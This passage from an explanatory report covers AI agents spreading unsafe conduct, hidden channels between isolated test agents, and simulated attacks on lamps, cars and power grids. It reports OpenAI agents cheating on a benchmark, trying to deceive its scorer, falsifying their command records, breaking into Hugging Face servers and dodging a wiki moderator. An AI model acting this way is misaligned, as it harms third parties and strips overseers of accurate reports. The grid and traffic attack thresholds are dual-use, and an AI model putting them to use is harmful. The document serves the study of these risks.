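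Each model was tested on each scenario only once per condition, so one scenario accounts for five percentage points. With the history, nine scenarios changed from harmless to harmful for DeepSeek and none changed the other way, which would be unlikely by chance. For Qwen, two became harmful and one became harmless. There were also too few normal tasks to show that agents rarely cause harm by themselves. An agent that caused harm on 13.9 percent of such tasks would still cause none in 20 tasks about 5 percent of the time.

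To find out which part of the history mattered, Wu and colleagues cut it off after about a quarter, a half or three quarters of the earlier agent's output. GLM-5.3-Flash did harm in six of 60 runs with these partial histories, and in all six the history ended with a complete command. There was no harm in the 38 runs where the history broke off in the middle of reasoning or ordinary text. DeepSeek did no harm with any partial history, but did harm in 85 percent of runs with the full one.

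A complete command therefore seems to have more influence than a long, unfinished argument, although the researchers did not vary the two separately. DeepSeek's zeros are also less reassuring than they look, because in those runs it always timed out or left the task unresolved instead of completing it safely. In a city, an agent that took over a half-finished payment could pay the wrong person or leave everyone waiting, and a log of harmful actions would record only the wrong payment.

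Wu and colleagues stress that these tests do not demonstrate a self-sustaining outbreak, because the researchers arranged the single handoff themselves. Unsafe plans that arise naturally may also be more or less convincing than the artificial histories.

### Hidden paths between separate agents

To spread an unsafe plan, agents also need a way to communicate. The same researchers studied whether agents meant to work separately can exchange information, a question raised by the Hugging Face and DSEWiki incidents, in which OpenAI's agents used shared message boards. They examined 14 set-ups for testing agents, from 15 public collections of software, and ran five experiments on some of these set-ups.

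In one popular tool, mini-SWE-agent, each test runs in its own container, a software environment kept separate from others on the same machine. But the tool's default settings put the containers on a common network. The researchers started a small service in one container and used a second container to read three newly created pieces of text from it. Switching off the second container's network blocked this connection and left the rest working.

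The same kind of transfer failed in Harbor, another testing tool, which gave each project its own network. In the scoring software for SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tests, one attempt could overwrite another's files. Some tests of web-browsing agents used shared accounts on the same website, so one agent could in principle leave text for the next, even if they never ran at the same time.

No AI model took part in these experiments, and the researchers gave the receiving container the location to check, so the experiments show that a path existed but not that an agent would have found it. City departments' agents could be connected in the same way if they run on one supplier's default network or use the same account in a records system. An administrator's diagram would show the agents as separate, and the administrator would find the link only by trying to send something from one to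 the other.

### Preferences that spread without an instruction

Agents may also influence one another when nobody tells them to spread anything. In *Contagion Networks*, Liu (2026) studied three agents that ran on a DeepSeek model and judged one another's work. One was told to prefer step-by-step reasoning, one was told to prefer evidence, and one had neutral instructions. An agent answered each question in two of five possible styles, another agent picked the better answer, and a simple rule made the winning style more likely next time. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the answering agent's mix of styles had moved.

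The coefficients, averaged over two to four repetitions, ranged from 0.14 to 0.30, where 0 means no movement. Multiplying them along a chain of three handoffs left about 1.3 percent, which Liu interprets as the preference quickly dying out. When all three agents judged one another, their mix of styles became 0.9 to 1.6 percent less varied on a standard measure, but Liu ran that test only once.

It is doubtful that the coefficients measure contagion, because they record how far an agent moved but not whether it moved towards the judge's preference. Random drift therefore counts as well. Liu checked this by replacing the judges with coin flips. The paper reports that comparison twice, with different figures. In one place, the average is 0.202 with real judges and 0.134 with coin flips. In the other, it is higher with coin flips, at 0.169 compared with 0.149 for real judges. Neither difference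 is statistically significant.

The claim that preferences "cascade" through a fully connected group is even weaker. Liu tests whether the largest eigenvalue of the influence matrix exceeds 1, but the matrix gives every agent an influence of 1 on itself, so any influence between agents pushes the value above 1. Even the coin flips scored about 1.19. Liu acknowledges that the test is nearly circular and recommends leaving out self-influence, which lowers the values to 0.391 for the DeepSeek agents and 0.296 for a mixed group of GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude, both well below the threshold.

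Subliminal learning is a subtler form of transmission and could be harder to defend against. It occurs when a language model passes on a trait through data that seem unrelated to that trait. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) studied a version that spreads between agents. As Papadopoulos and colleagues describe it, harmless-looking conversations containing specially chosen words shifted agents' preferences for particular animals, without either agent detecting it.

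A liking for one animal would not harm a city, but the method matters because the conversation contains no request to pass something on, which is what the warning paragraph tells agents to look for. Papadopoulos and colleagues acknowledge that their breeding method was unlikely to produce such a subtle message, and that one might work even on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### How the experiments compare

| Experiment | What passed between agents | Handoffs | Main comparison |
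|---|---|---|---|
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, coding team | A belief | One or more | Different models, beliefs and networks |
| Papadopoulos and colleagues, chains | A belief or a request for action | Up to ten | Different models and situations, with and without a warning |
| Wu and colleagues | An unfinished harmful task | One | A normal task and a direct harmful request |
| Liu | A preferred style of reasoning | Up to three | Judges replaced by coin flips |

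Only the chain experiments come close to measuring the quantity used in the epidemic model, because they count a success only when the recipient is likely to pass the message on. Wu and colleagues have the clearest control, since they keep the harmful goal, the tools and the case the same and change only how the task arrives. Apart from chance variation between single runs, the difference in results must therefore come from that change.

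The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on harmful content. It spread less well than benign content in the mind-virus tests, but most models in RogueHandoff-20 readily completed harmful tasks that they inherited. One possible reason is that a mind virus has to persuade an agent, whereas an inherited task presents the decision as already made. But the studies mostly used different models, which could also explain the difference.

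Combining the two designs would help settle this. Researchers could give one agent an unfinished harmful task, let it work with others on ordinary jobs, and count how many of the others carry out the task and how many pass it on. Wu and colleagues propose a similar experiment that would vary the network, the position of the first unsafe agent and the defences. It would also have to distinguish agents that got the plan from another agent from those that produced it independently.

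## Simulations of attacks and failures across a city

The experiments with agents ran on a few computers, where distance and physical capacity made no difference. In a city, a failure also has to cross streets, gaps in radio coverage and power lines. Researchers have estimated how attacks using smart lamps, internet-connected cars and household appliances would unfold, but only the lamp study deals with contagion. The car and appliance studies assume that an attacker already controls the devices, and calculate the physical damage.

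### A worm that jumps between lamps

In 2016, researchers from the Weizmann Institute of Science and Dalhousie University built a proof-of-concept worm for Philips Hue smart lamps. Walsh (2016), in *Drone Hack Targets Philips Hue Lights, ZigBee*, reports that it exploited flaws in the lamps' wireless protocols and replaced their firmware (built-in software). In their paper, "IoT Goes Nuclear" (IoT is the "internet of things"), the researchers compared the spread to a chain reaction. Philips issued a security patch.

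Each infected lamp can infect only the lamps within its radio range, so whether the worm can cross a city is a percolation problem. If lamps are scattered at random, a cluster that spans the city appears once lamps have about 4.5 others within range on average. With an assumed range of 100 metres, such a cluster requires about 143 lamps per square kilometre, or 14,300 in a city of 100 square kilometres. With a range of 50 metres, it requires four times as many, because each lamp covers a quarter of the area.

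The weakest assumption in such an estimate is that lamps are scattered at random. Real lamps cluster in apartment blocks and offices, so a worm could spread through a dense district even if the city as a whole had too few lamps for it to cross. A river wider than the radio range could also stop a worm in a city that has enough lamps according to the formula. Patched lamps don't count toward the number needed, so if a random half of the lamps are patched, the city needs twice as many lamps before the worm can cross it.

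The researchers attacked real lamps, but they only calculated how the worm would spread across a city, and nobody has released it in one. Distance would not limit spread among AI agents that communicate over the internet, as it does among the lamps.

### Halted cars in Manhattan

*Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2019) models what would happen if many cars in Manhattan stopped at the same moment. The model leaves out how an attacker stops the cars, so it would give the same result if a faulty update stopped them. It could also apply to robotaxis that make a minimal-risk stop, as they did in Wuhan.

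One halted car blocks a single-lane road, but blocking a two-lane road takes two halted cars almost side by side. In the model, each car takes up seven metres of road, so a third car cannot weave between two whose centres are less than 14 metres apart. On a two-lane road one kilometre long, two randomly placed cars in different lanes are that close about 2.8 percent of the time. If six cars halt in each lane, there are 36 pairs of cars in different lanes, and the chance that at least one pair blocks the road is 1 − (1 − 0.028)³⁶, or about 64 percent. A three-lane road is less likely to be blocked because it takes a row of three halted cars across the road.

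| Lanes on a one-kilometre road | Chance of a blockage with 6 halted cars per lane | Chance of a blockage with 13 halted cars per lane |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 64% | 99% |
| 3 | 15% | 82% |

Six cars per lane is less than 5 percent of the number that would fit bumper to bumper. The formula closely matched simulated traffic and recordings of real drivers on US roads. Vivek and colleagues also report that traffic stopped completely in about 85 percent of their simulations of a three-lane road. But those simulations varied the share of halted cars from none to all, so the figure does not measure how likely a real attack is to stop traffic.

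To model all of Manhattan, the researchers took its streets from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. They blocked each street at random, with the probability given by the formula, and looked for the largest group of intersections that drivers could still travel between. With fewer than about ten halted cars per kilometre of lane, only small areas were cut off, and almost every intersection still had a route to a hospital and a fire station.

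At about 13 cars per kilometre of lane, the street network broke into pieces of similar size, and access to emergency services fell sharply. That density is about 10 percent of the cars that would fit on Manhattan's streets, or 30 percent of those on them in moderate traffic. Above 20 cars per kilometre of lane, almost every street was blocked.

Smaller numbers of halted cars could still paralyse a neighbourhood. With 2,500 halted cars, more than 95 percent of Manhattan's streets remained open, but in one run the cars blocked over 70 percent of the streets in the area just south of Central Park. Waymo's fleet averages at most 300 cars per city it serves, although the cars are unlikely to be spread evenly. In this model, a robotaxi fleet of that size could block single-lane streets and jam a district, but would be far too small to break up a street network like Manhattan's.

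An attack on ordinary cars could involve many more vehicles. Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors each made about 10 percent of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues calculate that halting one company's cars in rush hour would have a more than 40 percent chance of fragmenting Manhattan, and halting two companies' cars would have a more than 95 percent chance.

This calculation seems to count every registered car, including those with no internet connection. A follow-up by Vivek, *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020), cites an estimate that only 20 percent of US vehicles could connect to the internet. If the same were true of each company's cars, an attack on one company would have halted about 2 percent of all cars, rather than 10 percent. The 10 percent figure becomes more realistic as newer, connected cars replace older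 ones.

In other respects, the model may understate the danger. It describes the moment after the cars stop, before queues have formed behind them. In separate simulations on a grid like Manhattan's, Vivek and colleagues found that traffic slowed even when the number of halted cars was below the threshold. They estimated that disruptive jams start at about five halted cars per kilometre of lane. The follow-up simulated jams that spread outwards from the blocked vehicles.

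The model also ignores cars that halt in intersections. Vivek and colleagues justify this by estimating that it would affect only about one intersection in the whole city. But their example is a one-kilometre, two-lane road with 15 halted cars per lane. The formula already gives that road a 99.8 percent chance of being blocked, so including the intersection can hardly make a difference. On a 100-metre block at the critical density, adding a 20-metre intersection raises the chance of a blockage from about 40 to 45 percent. Manhattan might therefore fragment with fewer halted cars than the model predicts.

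As a defence, Vivek and colleagues suggest dividing connected cars among 20 separate networks. An attacker who broke into one would control 5 percent of the cars and have a less than 10 percent chance of fragmenting the city. This would not protect against the same faulty update reaching cars on all 20 networks.

### Hijacked appliances and the power grid

A power grid must match supply to demand at every moment. If demand suddenly rises, the generators slow down and the grid's frequency falls below its normal value (60 hertz in North America). If the frequency falls too far, protective equipment disconnects the generators to prevent damage. A smaller rise in demand may leave the frequency almost unchanged but push more current through lines already near their limit.

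*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) examines what an attacker could do to a power grid by switching many internet-connected appliances on or off at once. An air conditioner draws about one kilowatt and an electric water heater about five. The attacker would not need access to the grid's control system, and the operator would see the change in total demand but not which homes had caused it.

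The researchers could find no large, realistic grid model for studying frequency, so they used a separate model for it, a standard test grid with nine nodes and 315 megawatts of demand that simplifies the grid in western North America. A rise in demand of about 30 percent, equivalent to switching on 90,000 air conditioners or 18,000 water heaters, disconnected all the generators within ten seconds. The grid was more vulnerable when its generators had less inertia, meaning less energy stored in their rotating parts to slow changes in frequency. Wind and solar power usually reduce inertia, so an attack that failed once could succeed on a windier day.

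The researchers simulated overloaded lines using detailed models of the Polish grid at its summer peaks in 2004 and 2008. In the 2008 model, a 1 percent rise in demand started a cascade that disabled 263 lines and cut off 86 percent of demand. To cause that rise, an attacker would need to control about 210,000 air conditioners, equivalent to 1.5 percent of Polish households. The same rise in the 2004 model disabled one line and cut off no demand. The researchers suggest the outcomes differed because the lines in the 2008 model were already closer to capacity.

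The attacker could also raise demand in some places and lower it in others, leaving the total unchanged. In the 2008 model, changes equivalent to 80,000 air conditioners cut off 85 percent of demand. The 2004 model had no outage even when the change in each place was ten times as large.

Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that their cascades may be the worst case, because they did not fully include the systems that grids use to stop failures from spreading. Air conditioners also take 10 to 15 seconds to reach full power, which makes a sudden jump in demand harder to produce. All the hijacked appliances also have to be on the same grid, while ordinary botnets can use devices anywhere.

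### The same attack with grid protections

*Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) added the missing protections. The most important is under-frequency load shedding, which automatically disconnects some customers when the grid's frequency falls, so that the generators can keep running. In the model, it disconnects 5 percent of demand at 59.3 hertz, and the total rises to 15 percent at 58.9 hertz and 25 percent at 58.3 hertz. Operators choose in advance which customers to disconnect, and they exclude hospitals and other critical users.

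They first tested the protection, load shedding, on the same nine-node grid. Without it, a 15 percent rise in demand disconnected every generator. With it, the grid disconnected 15 percent of demand, and all the generators and lines kept working. Because the grid and the attack were the same, this is the clearest evidence that load shedding accounts for much of the difference between the two studies.

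The main test used a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 nodes and about 82 gigawatts of demand. The operator did not allow the researchers to name the grid.

| Study | Grid model | Rise in demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2008 | 1% | 263 lines fail and 86% of demand is cut off |
| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | 1% | One line fails, with no outage |
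| Soltan and colleagues | Poland, 2004 | 10% | 11 lines fail and 46% of demand is cut off |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 1% | Frequency falls slightly, with no outage |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 10% | Load shedding cuts off 5% of demand |
| Huang and colleagues | North American region | 30% | Load shedding cuts off 25% of demand and the grid splits into islands |

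A 10 percent rise would take more than eight million air conditioners or about 1.6 million water heaters. The Kimwolf botnet had at least 1.6 million devices, but most were television boxes, which use little power. An attacker would need a similar number of water heaters, all in one region.

Huang and colleagues also simulated a 30 percent cut in demand. The frequency rose so far that protective equipment disconnected a quarter of the region's generation, and the frequency then returned to nearly 60 hertz. Repeated attacks could leave no more customers available for load shedding, but each round would probably also disconnect some of the appliances the attacker controls.

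Huang and colleagues doubted the 1 percent result for Poland in particular. Grid operators have to follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working after losing any single component, such as a large power station. Texas keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve for this purpose, while 1 percent of its peak demand is only about 700 megawatts. They concluded that the Polish model did not satisfy the rule.

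Soltan and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection, arguing that a rise in demand across the whole grid changes power flows differently from the loss of one generator, so a grid that survives one may not survive the other. They are right, but a grid that could lose 86 percent of its demand after a 1 percent rise would be at risk whenever an unexpectedly hot afternoon raised demand. The cascade model also disconnected each line as soon as its load exceeded the rated capacity, while real lines can usually carry an overload for a time. The Polish figure is therefore better evidence that heavily loaded grids are fragile than of the damage 210,000 air conditioners could cause in Poland.

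### Limits of the protected model

The more reassuring study also has weaknesses. In its simulations, overload protection disconnects a line only when the current exceeds twice the line's limit. A smaller overload can heat a line until it sags into a tree, as probably happened to the second Swiss line before Italy's 2003 blackout. Huang and colleagues mention this danger but do not simulate it. They also assume every protection works as intended, although load shedding failed to save the Italian grid.

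In one test, the attacker raised demand and then cut it sharply, and the frequency settled at about 61.7 hertz. Huang and colleagues point out that this is just below the 61.8 hertz at which generators disconnect immediately. But under the settings they used, generators also disconnect after 30 seconds at 61.6 hertz or above. The generators would therefore stay connected only if grid operators or automatic controls brought the frequency below 61.6 hertz within 30 seconds.

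The 2019 study also simulated hijacked appliances spread evenly over the grid. Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah (2022), in *MaDIoT 2.0*, found that evenly spread attacks mostly failed against a protected grid, but that attacks aimed at its weak points succeeded much more often. This corrects the earlier result, and Cardenas worked on both studies. *Uncovering Load-Altering Attacks Against N-1 Secure Power Grids* (2023) also criticizes the 2019 study for covering only a few attacks and grid conditions.

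An official at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory considered such attacks unlikely but thought they could become more likely, according to Route Fifty (2019). Protection against overloaded lines may be fairly cheap. In *Protecting the Grid against MAD Attacks* (2019), Soltan and colleagues proposed setting each generator's output so that the lines have room for a sudden change in demand. On a 39-node model of the New England grid, the better of their two methods protected against changes of up to 8 percent and raised operating costs by at most 2 percent.

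A city can be harmed even if the grid does not collapse completely. In a region with 82 gigawatts of demand, load shedding that cuts off 5 percent removes about four gigawatts, which could leave whole urban districts without power. The simulations represent all the customers in a large area as a single point on the grid, so they cannot show which districts would lose power, or whether a city's traffic signals, water pumps or data centres would be affected.

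### From infected agents to physical damage

None of these studies models an infection spreading through AI agents. The lamp worm is a fixed program, and the models of cars and appliances start from an assumed number of hijacked devices. An epidemic model of agents could estimate that number. Suppose AI home assistants control appliances that account for 10 percent of a region's demand, and a malicious instruction reaches 64 percent of the assistants, as in the earlier example with R0 = 1.6. The attacker would then control 6.4 percent of demand, which is between the 1 and 10 percent rises that Huang and colleagues tested.

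The weak point in joining the models this way is timing, because the simulations assume that every car stops, or every appliance switches on, at the same moment. An unsafe plan that passed between assistants over several hours would change demand gradually, giving operators time to start more power stations. If cars stopped one by one, there would be time to tow some away. To cause the sudden damage in the simulations, the infected agents would have to wait and then act together, and operators might discover the infection during the wait.

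A shared fault can stop a whole fleet at once. The Manhattan model may therefore be more useful for understanding a faulty update to a large car company's vehicles than for understanding contagion between AI agents.

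## Incidents in which AI agents spread unsafe conduct

In 2026, large groups of OpenAI's agents used improvised message boards to share ways of cheating on tests, first on the company's own servers and a public wiki, and later in an attack on another company. These events were not planned as experiments on contagion. In each case, many agents misbehaved in the same way within days. The agents may have picked up the behavior from one another, or behaved alike because they ran on the same models and faced the same tasks.

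### The break-in at Hugging Face

During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The most detailed account of their behaviour is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to OpenAI for six days, where they examined the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of their actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes it.

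The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw and asks it to use the flaw to retrieve secret text, called a flag. Its developers estimate that this is impossible for 30 to 40 percent of the programs. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated, but they all installed software from the same internal store. Agents with impossible tasks searched the store for a way to cheat, noticed traces of other agents and found they could leave messages there.

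The main board started late on 8 July, when an agent with an impossible task asked for ideas. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag, so hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive that check. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI was not using such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

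On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, the same agent found a weakness in how Hugging Face processed uploaded data. Another agent reproduced the attack and posted the method, and hundreds of others stopped their own work to join. About 700 agents eventually took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined.

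OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, and METR could not determine why. Hugging Face cut off access on 13 July, according to Dubach's summary of the company's timeline.

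More than two weeks earlier, on 27 June, a monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI. Staff traced the activity to agents using the software store as a message board, but decided that the test did not need to stop. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

### Why the agents joined

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so that they could deceive it. Early coverage, such as Fortune (2026), had said they were looking for answers to the test. METR used an AI model to classify the recorded reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could be assigned more than one reason.

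| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scoring program or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Obtain credentials or access to shared systems | 66 |
| Explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Carry out work assigned by or divided with other agents | 25 |
| Reset the program they had to break into | 25 |
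| Help other agents | 21 |

OpenAI's report still describes the agents as looking for solutions. Its account is closer to METR's than it seems, since most agents had both motives and METR found the two hard to tell apart. METR's classifications are also uncertain because it did not check them in detail. Its main analysis model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had powered about 5 percent of the agents in the attack, and METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing.

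Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One refused to take part. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, but dropped the idea when a third agent objected. METR found that between three and six agents considered alerting a person, but none did. A city that relied on its agents to report one another's misconduct might therefore receive no reports, even if the agents knew the conduct was wrong.

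### A public wiki as a message board

On 4 September, Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had also used DseWiki, a German site for programmers that anyone can edit. Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the activity in late August while searching the internet for unauthorised behaviour by agents. According to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it.

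According to tbreak, the researchers' reconstruction shows that agents first tried to edit a group of German wikis on 11 May and succeeded on 24 May. At first, they posted collections of links. In June, they began to address one another, share answers and exchange ways to get around their restrictions. They made about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison. The activity stopped on 22 June and resumed only briefly, on 1 and 2 July.

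Reuters counted more than 15,000 edits, while Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports 18,000 messages under 3,700 names. The totals may differ because one edit can add several messages. The number of names doesn't reliably show how many agents there were, because the agents chose their own names.

The site's moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and spent at least a few minutes every evening for six weeks deleting pages by hand, according to Business Today (2026). The agents could replace pages faster than one person could delete them, and when they noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order, they made backup copies with names beginning with "ZZZ".

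Other researchers soon found more sites. In a later report, Reuters counted at least ten, including a chemistry wiki set up by a schoolteacher and the personal websites of two Polish technology workers. OpenAI had not publicly explained how or why its agents came to use the sites.

### Contagion or a shared cause

One agent that joined the attack on Hugging Face reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Its reasoning combined a cause that many agents shared (the impossible task) with contagion (following its peers).

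Wu and colleagues set out several ways agents could end up on the same board. They might have told one another about it through a hidden channel, received the same clues in their tasks, found it independently, or learned of it from the public web. Any of these would explain why they all ended up there. In the Hugging Face case, METR's records show agents finding the board while searching the software store they all used. This largely settles the question for that case, but it remains open for DseWiki.

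Much of the evidence suggests that the agents' conduct had a shared cause. OpenAI found that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These unsolved tasks made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer OpenAI let them work.

Agents had been leaving notes on an earlier board in the software store since May, when one asked others to upload a file it needed. On 6 July, after heavy agent activity had crashed the store, OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy, which wiped the messages. New agents started the following evening. Within little more than a day, they had created two new boards, and the agent that started the second did not know about the first.

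The new agents could not have got the idea from the erased messages. OpenAI thinks it came from their training, which had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels. The model behind most of the attack had also been trained while the earlier board existed. Erasing a board therefore removes the methods stored on it, but not the tendency to build another.

The early growth of the main board also fits a shared cause better than simple contagion. After three hours, 53 agents had posted on it. If that number had kept multiplying at the same rate, it would have reached about 2,800 after six hours, but it was only 76. Later increases came when OpenAI launched new batches of agents. The board resembled a contaminated well, which infects whoever drinks from it, except that the agents' own posts added to the contamination. The slowdown could also mean that few of the remaining agents were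 ready to join, so the growth figures do not rule out contagion.

The evidence for contagion is stronger for particular methods. At least three agents separately found ways to falsify their own command records, but their methods did not spread. On the afternoon of 9 July, another agent posted a working method with instructions. By the end of the day, at least 30 agents had falsified part of their records, and the total eventually reached at least 96. METR's timings are approximate, but this pattern of few inventors and many users is what one would expect if the method spread through the board.

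The attack itself followed a similar pattern. Participation among agents on the board rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent on 11 July, after one agent found the weakness and another posted how to exploit it. Hundreds of agents are unlikely to have discovered the same weakness independently that morning. However, the idea of using exposed Hugging Face credentials arose more than once, since agents had also used them in May, in work that OpenAI has not linked to the July break-in.

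Agents also recruited one another directly. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some agents persuaded others to risk failing their own tasks in experiments that would help the group. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool. This shared training may have made them more likely to accept such requests, which would have made contagion easier.

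The clearest sign of transmission between different models came on 19 July, when agents running on another internal OpenAI model found code and key material that earlier agents had left in the software store and used them to regain administrator access. The second model's later training was different, and its agents were working in a separate test. They could regain access from the files alone, without exchanging messages with the earlier agents.

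Similar names alone can mislead an investigator into concluding that one group of agents copied another. Agents on DseWiki used "ZZZ" in names so that alphabetical deletion would reach their copies last. Three weeks later, agents in OpenAI's software store began their messages with "zz", probably because the store listed entries in reverse order, which put these messages at the top.

A shared cause best explains why so many agents were willing to cheat and looked for a board, while contagion best explains how methods found by a few of them reached hundreds. METR collected records only from agents that had used the board, so the evidence does not give a reproduction number or show how many of these agents would have attacked Hugging Face without using it.

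OpenAI could check whether any of the tens of thousands of agents it launched had the same impossible task but did not read the board, and compare them with those that did. An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could give identical agents an empty board, a board with harmless messages or a board with an unsafe plan, then count how many act on the plan and pass it on. RogueHandoff-20 tested only a single handoff. Outsiders cannot run the experiment on the main model from the attack, because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted it.

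### Copying on Moltbook

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, shows that unsafe conduct does not necessarily spread just because agents can post in the same place. Papadopoulos and colleagues studied the most prominent attempt to start a mind virus there and traced most of the posts to a few coordinated accounts. If they had counted every copy as a new infection, the attempt would have looked like an outbreak.

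Moltbook is harder to interpret than OpenAI's boards because a person can tell an agent what to post, and this may not be clear from the text alone. Papadopoulos and colleagues did not measure what share of the posts people wrote, so their results do not show which ideas agents spread by themselves and which ones people sustained.

The agents' incentives may explain much of the difference between the two settings. Agents on OpenAI's board faced the same obstacle, and a message could help them get past it. On Moltbook, a request to repost something competed with unrelated posts and usually offered the reader nothing. A city's agents may be more like those on OpenAI's board if they work on similar tasks under the same rules.

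### From test runs to city services

Both major incidents involved agents from the same developer, but METR has documented dozens of cases of agent misconduct across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder. METR also notes reports that agents from other developers improvised message boards. However, the detailed evidence of methods spreading among hundreds of agents comes from OpenAI.

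The conditions were also unusual. About 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and did not intend to release. Their task in the test was to break into software, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that its customers' agents would have. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, agents' tendency to break into systems outside the task fell by a factor of more than 100 when they used the instructions and software of its public products. The DseWiki activity probably also came from internal testing, according to Ars Technica.

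Neither incident involved a city service, and an agent that handles permits would normally have fewer tools and less time than one built to test hacking ability. But the agent that first asked for help in OpenAI's software store was not doing a hacking task. It needed a protein database file that it could not reach. A permit agent waiting for a missing document could be in a similar position, and if it shared storage with other departments' agents, it could ask them for help there.

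## Outages in real cities and networks

None of the incidents with OpenAI's agents interrupted a city service, but outages in other systems have delayed ambulances, left passengers stuck on fast roads and stopped underground trains. Two of these outages involved fleets of driverless cars, and the others began in security software, a web company's bot filter and two power grids.

### Wuhan, March 2026

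On the evening of 31 March 2026, many of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis in Wuhan stopped in traffic. The police made a preliminary finding of "system failure", and two more specific explanations have appeared since.

One explanation is that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud servers. According to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), published in July, this triggered a minimal-risk stop, the programmed response of a driverless car that cannot continue safely. The article names no source for this, but it matches the early opinion of Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University. *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) quoted Zhu, who suspected a communication failure rather than a fault in the driving software.

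The other explanation is that Baidu engineers, without permission, told moving cars to stop where they were in order to collect data. NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, attributes this explanation to a preliminary inquiry. Carscoops attributes it to an unnamed source, so it is unclear how official it is.

Passengers' accounts fit the first explanation slightly better. One woman told reporters that her car warned of a problem for more than ten minutes before it stopped, according to HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？ 多人被困求救無門 武漢交警：系統故障無人傷*. A failing connection would explain that delay more easily than a single order to stop. But this is one passenger's recollection, and engineers could have sent the order to different cars at different times.

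Baidu has disclosed little. Its customer service told stranded passengers that there was a network problem. Baidu told one news site that the Wuhan service had resumed, but other outlets reported that it had confirmed a city-wide suspension on 1 April. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the company had still not published the cause or the changes it had made. An August update to the service's terms lists network faults, lost communication, hacking and power failures as known risks that passengers accept when they book.

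The speed of the failure is also uncertain, because nobody has published a record of when each car stopped. Police began receiving calls at about 8:57 p.m., according to *Apollo Go autonomous vehicles stall in Wuhan, causing traffic disruption* (Zhang, 2026). In a video cited by The Standard, a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped, while other reports range from 80 to about 200. Apollo Go had about 400 cars in the city, according to *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (星岛头条, 2026), so between a fifth and a half of the fleet stopped.

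Spread over a service area of 3,000 square kilometres, 100 cars is one for every 30 square kilometres, far too few to break up a road network in the way the Manhattan model describes. The danger came from where the cars stopped. Some were in the middle lanes of elevated ring roads, with traffic passing on both sides, and other vehicles ran into the back of several of them. Nobody was injured. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to get out, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan*. One man waited nearly two hours before his car moved itself to the hard shoulder at about 10 p.m., and he left only when police and an Apollo Go driver arrived an hour later.

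Police and company staff ended the emergency by going to the cars. The Wuhan service stayed closed for four months, then reopened in three districts in early August, according to 凤凰网科技's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026).

On either explanation, the Wuhan outage was a shared fault, because the cars depended on the same remote system and no car made another one fail. The collisions and traffic jams that followed were a small cascade from the robotaxis into ordinary traffic. Several Apollo Go cars had stalled in Wuhan in July 2024, and a map fault had suspended the service a month later, but neither of these smaller failures would have given the city reason to expect 100 cars to stop at once.

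### San Francisco, December 2025

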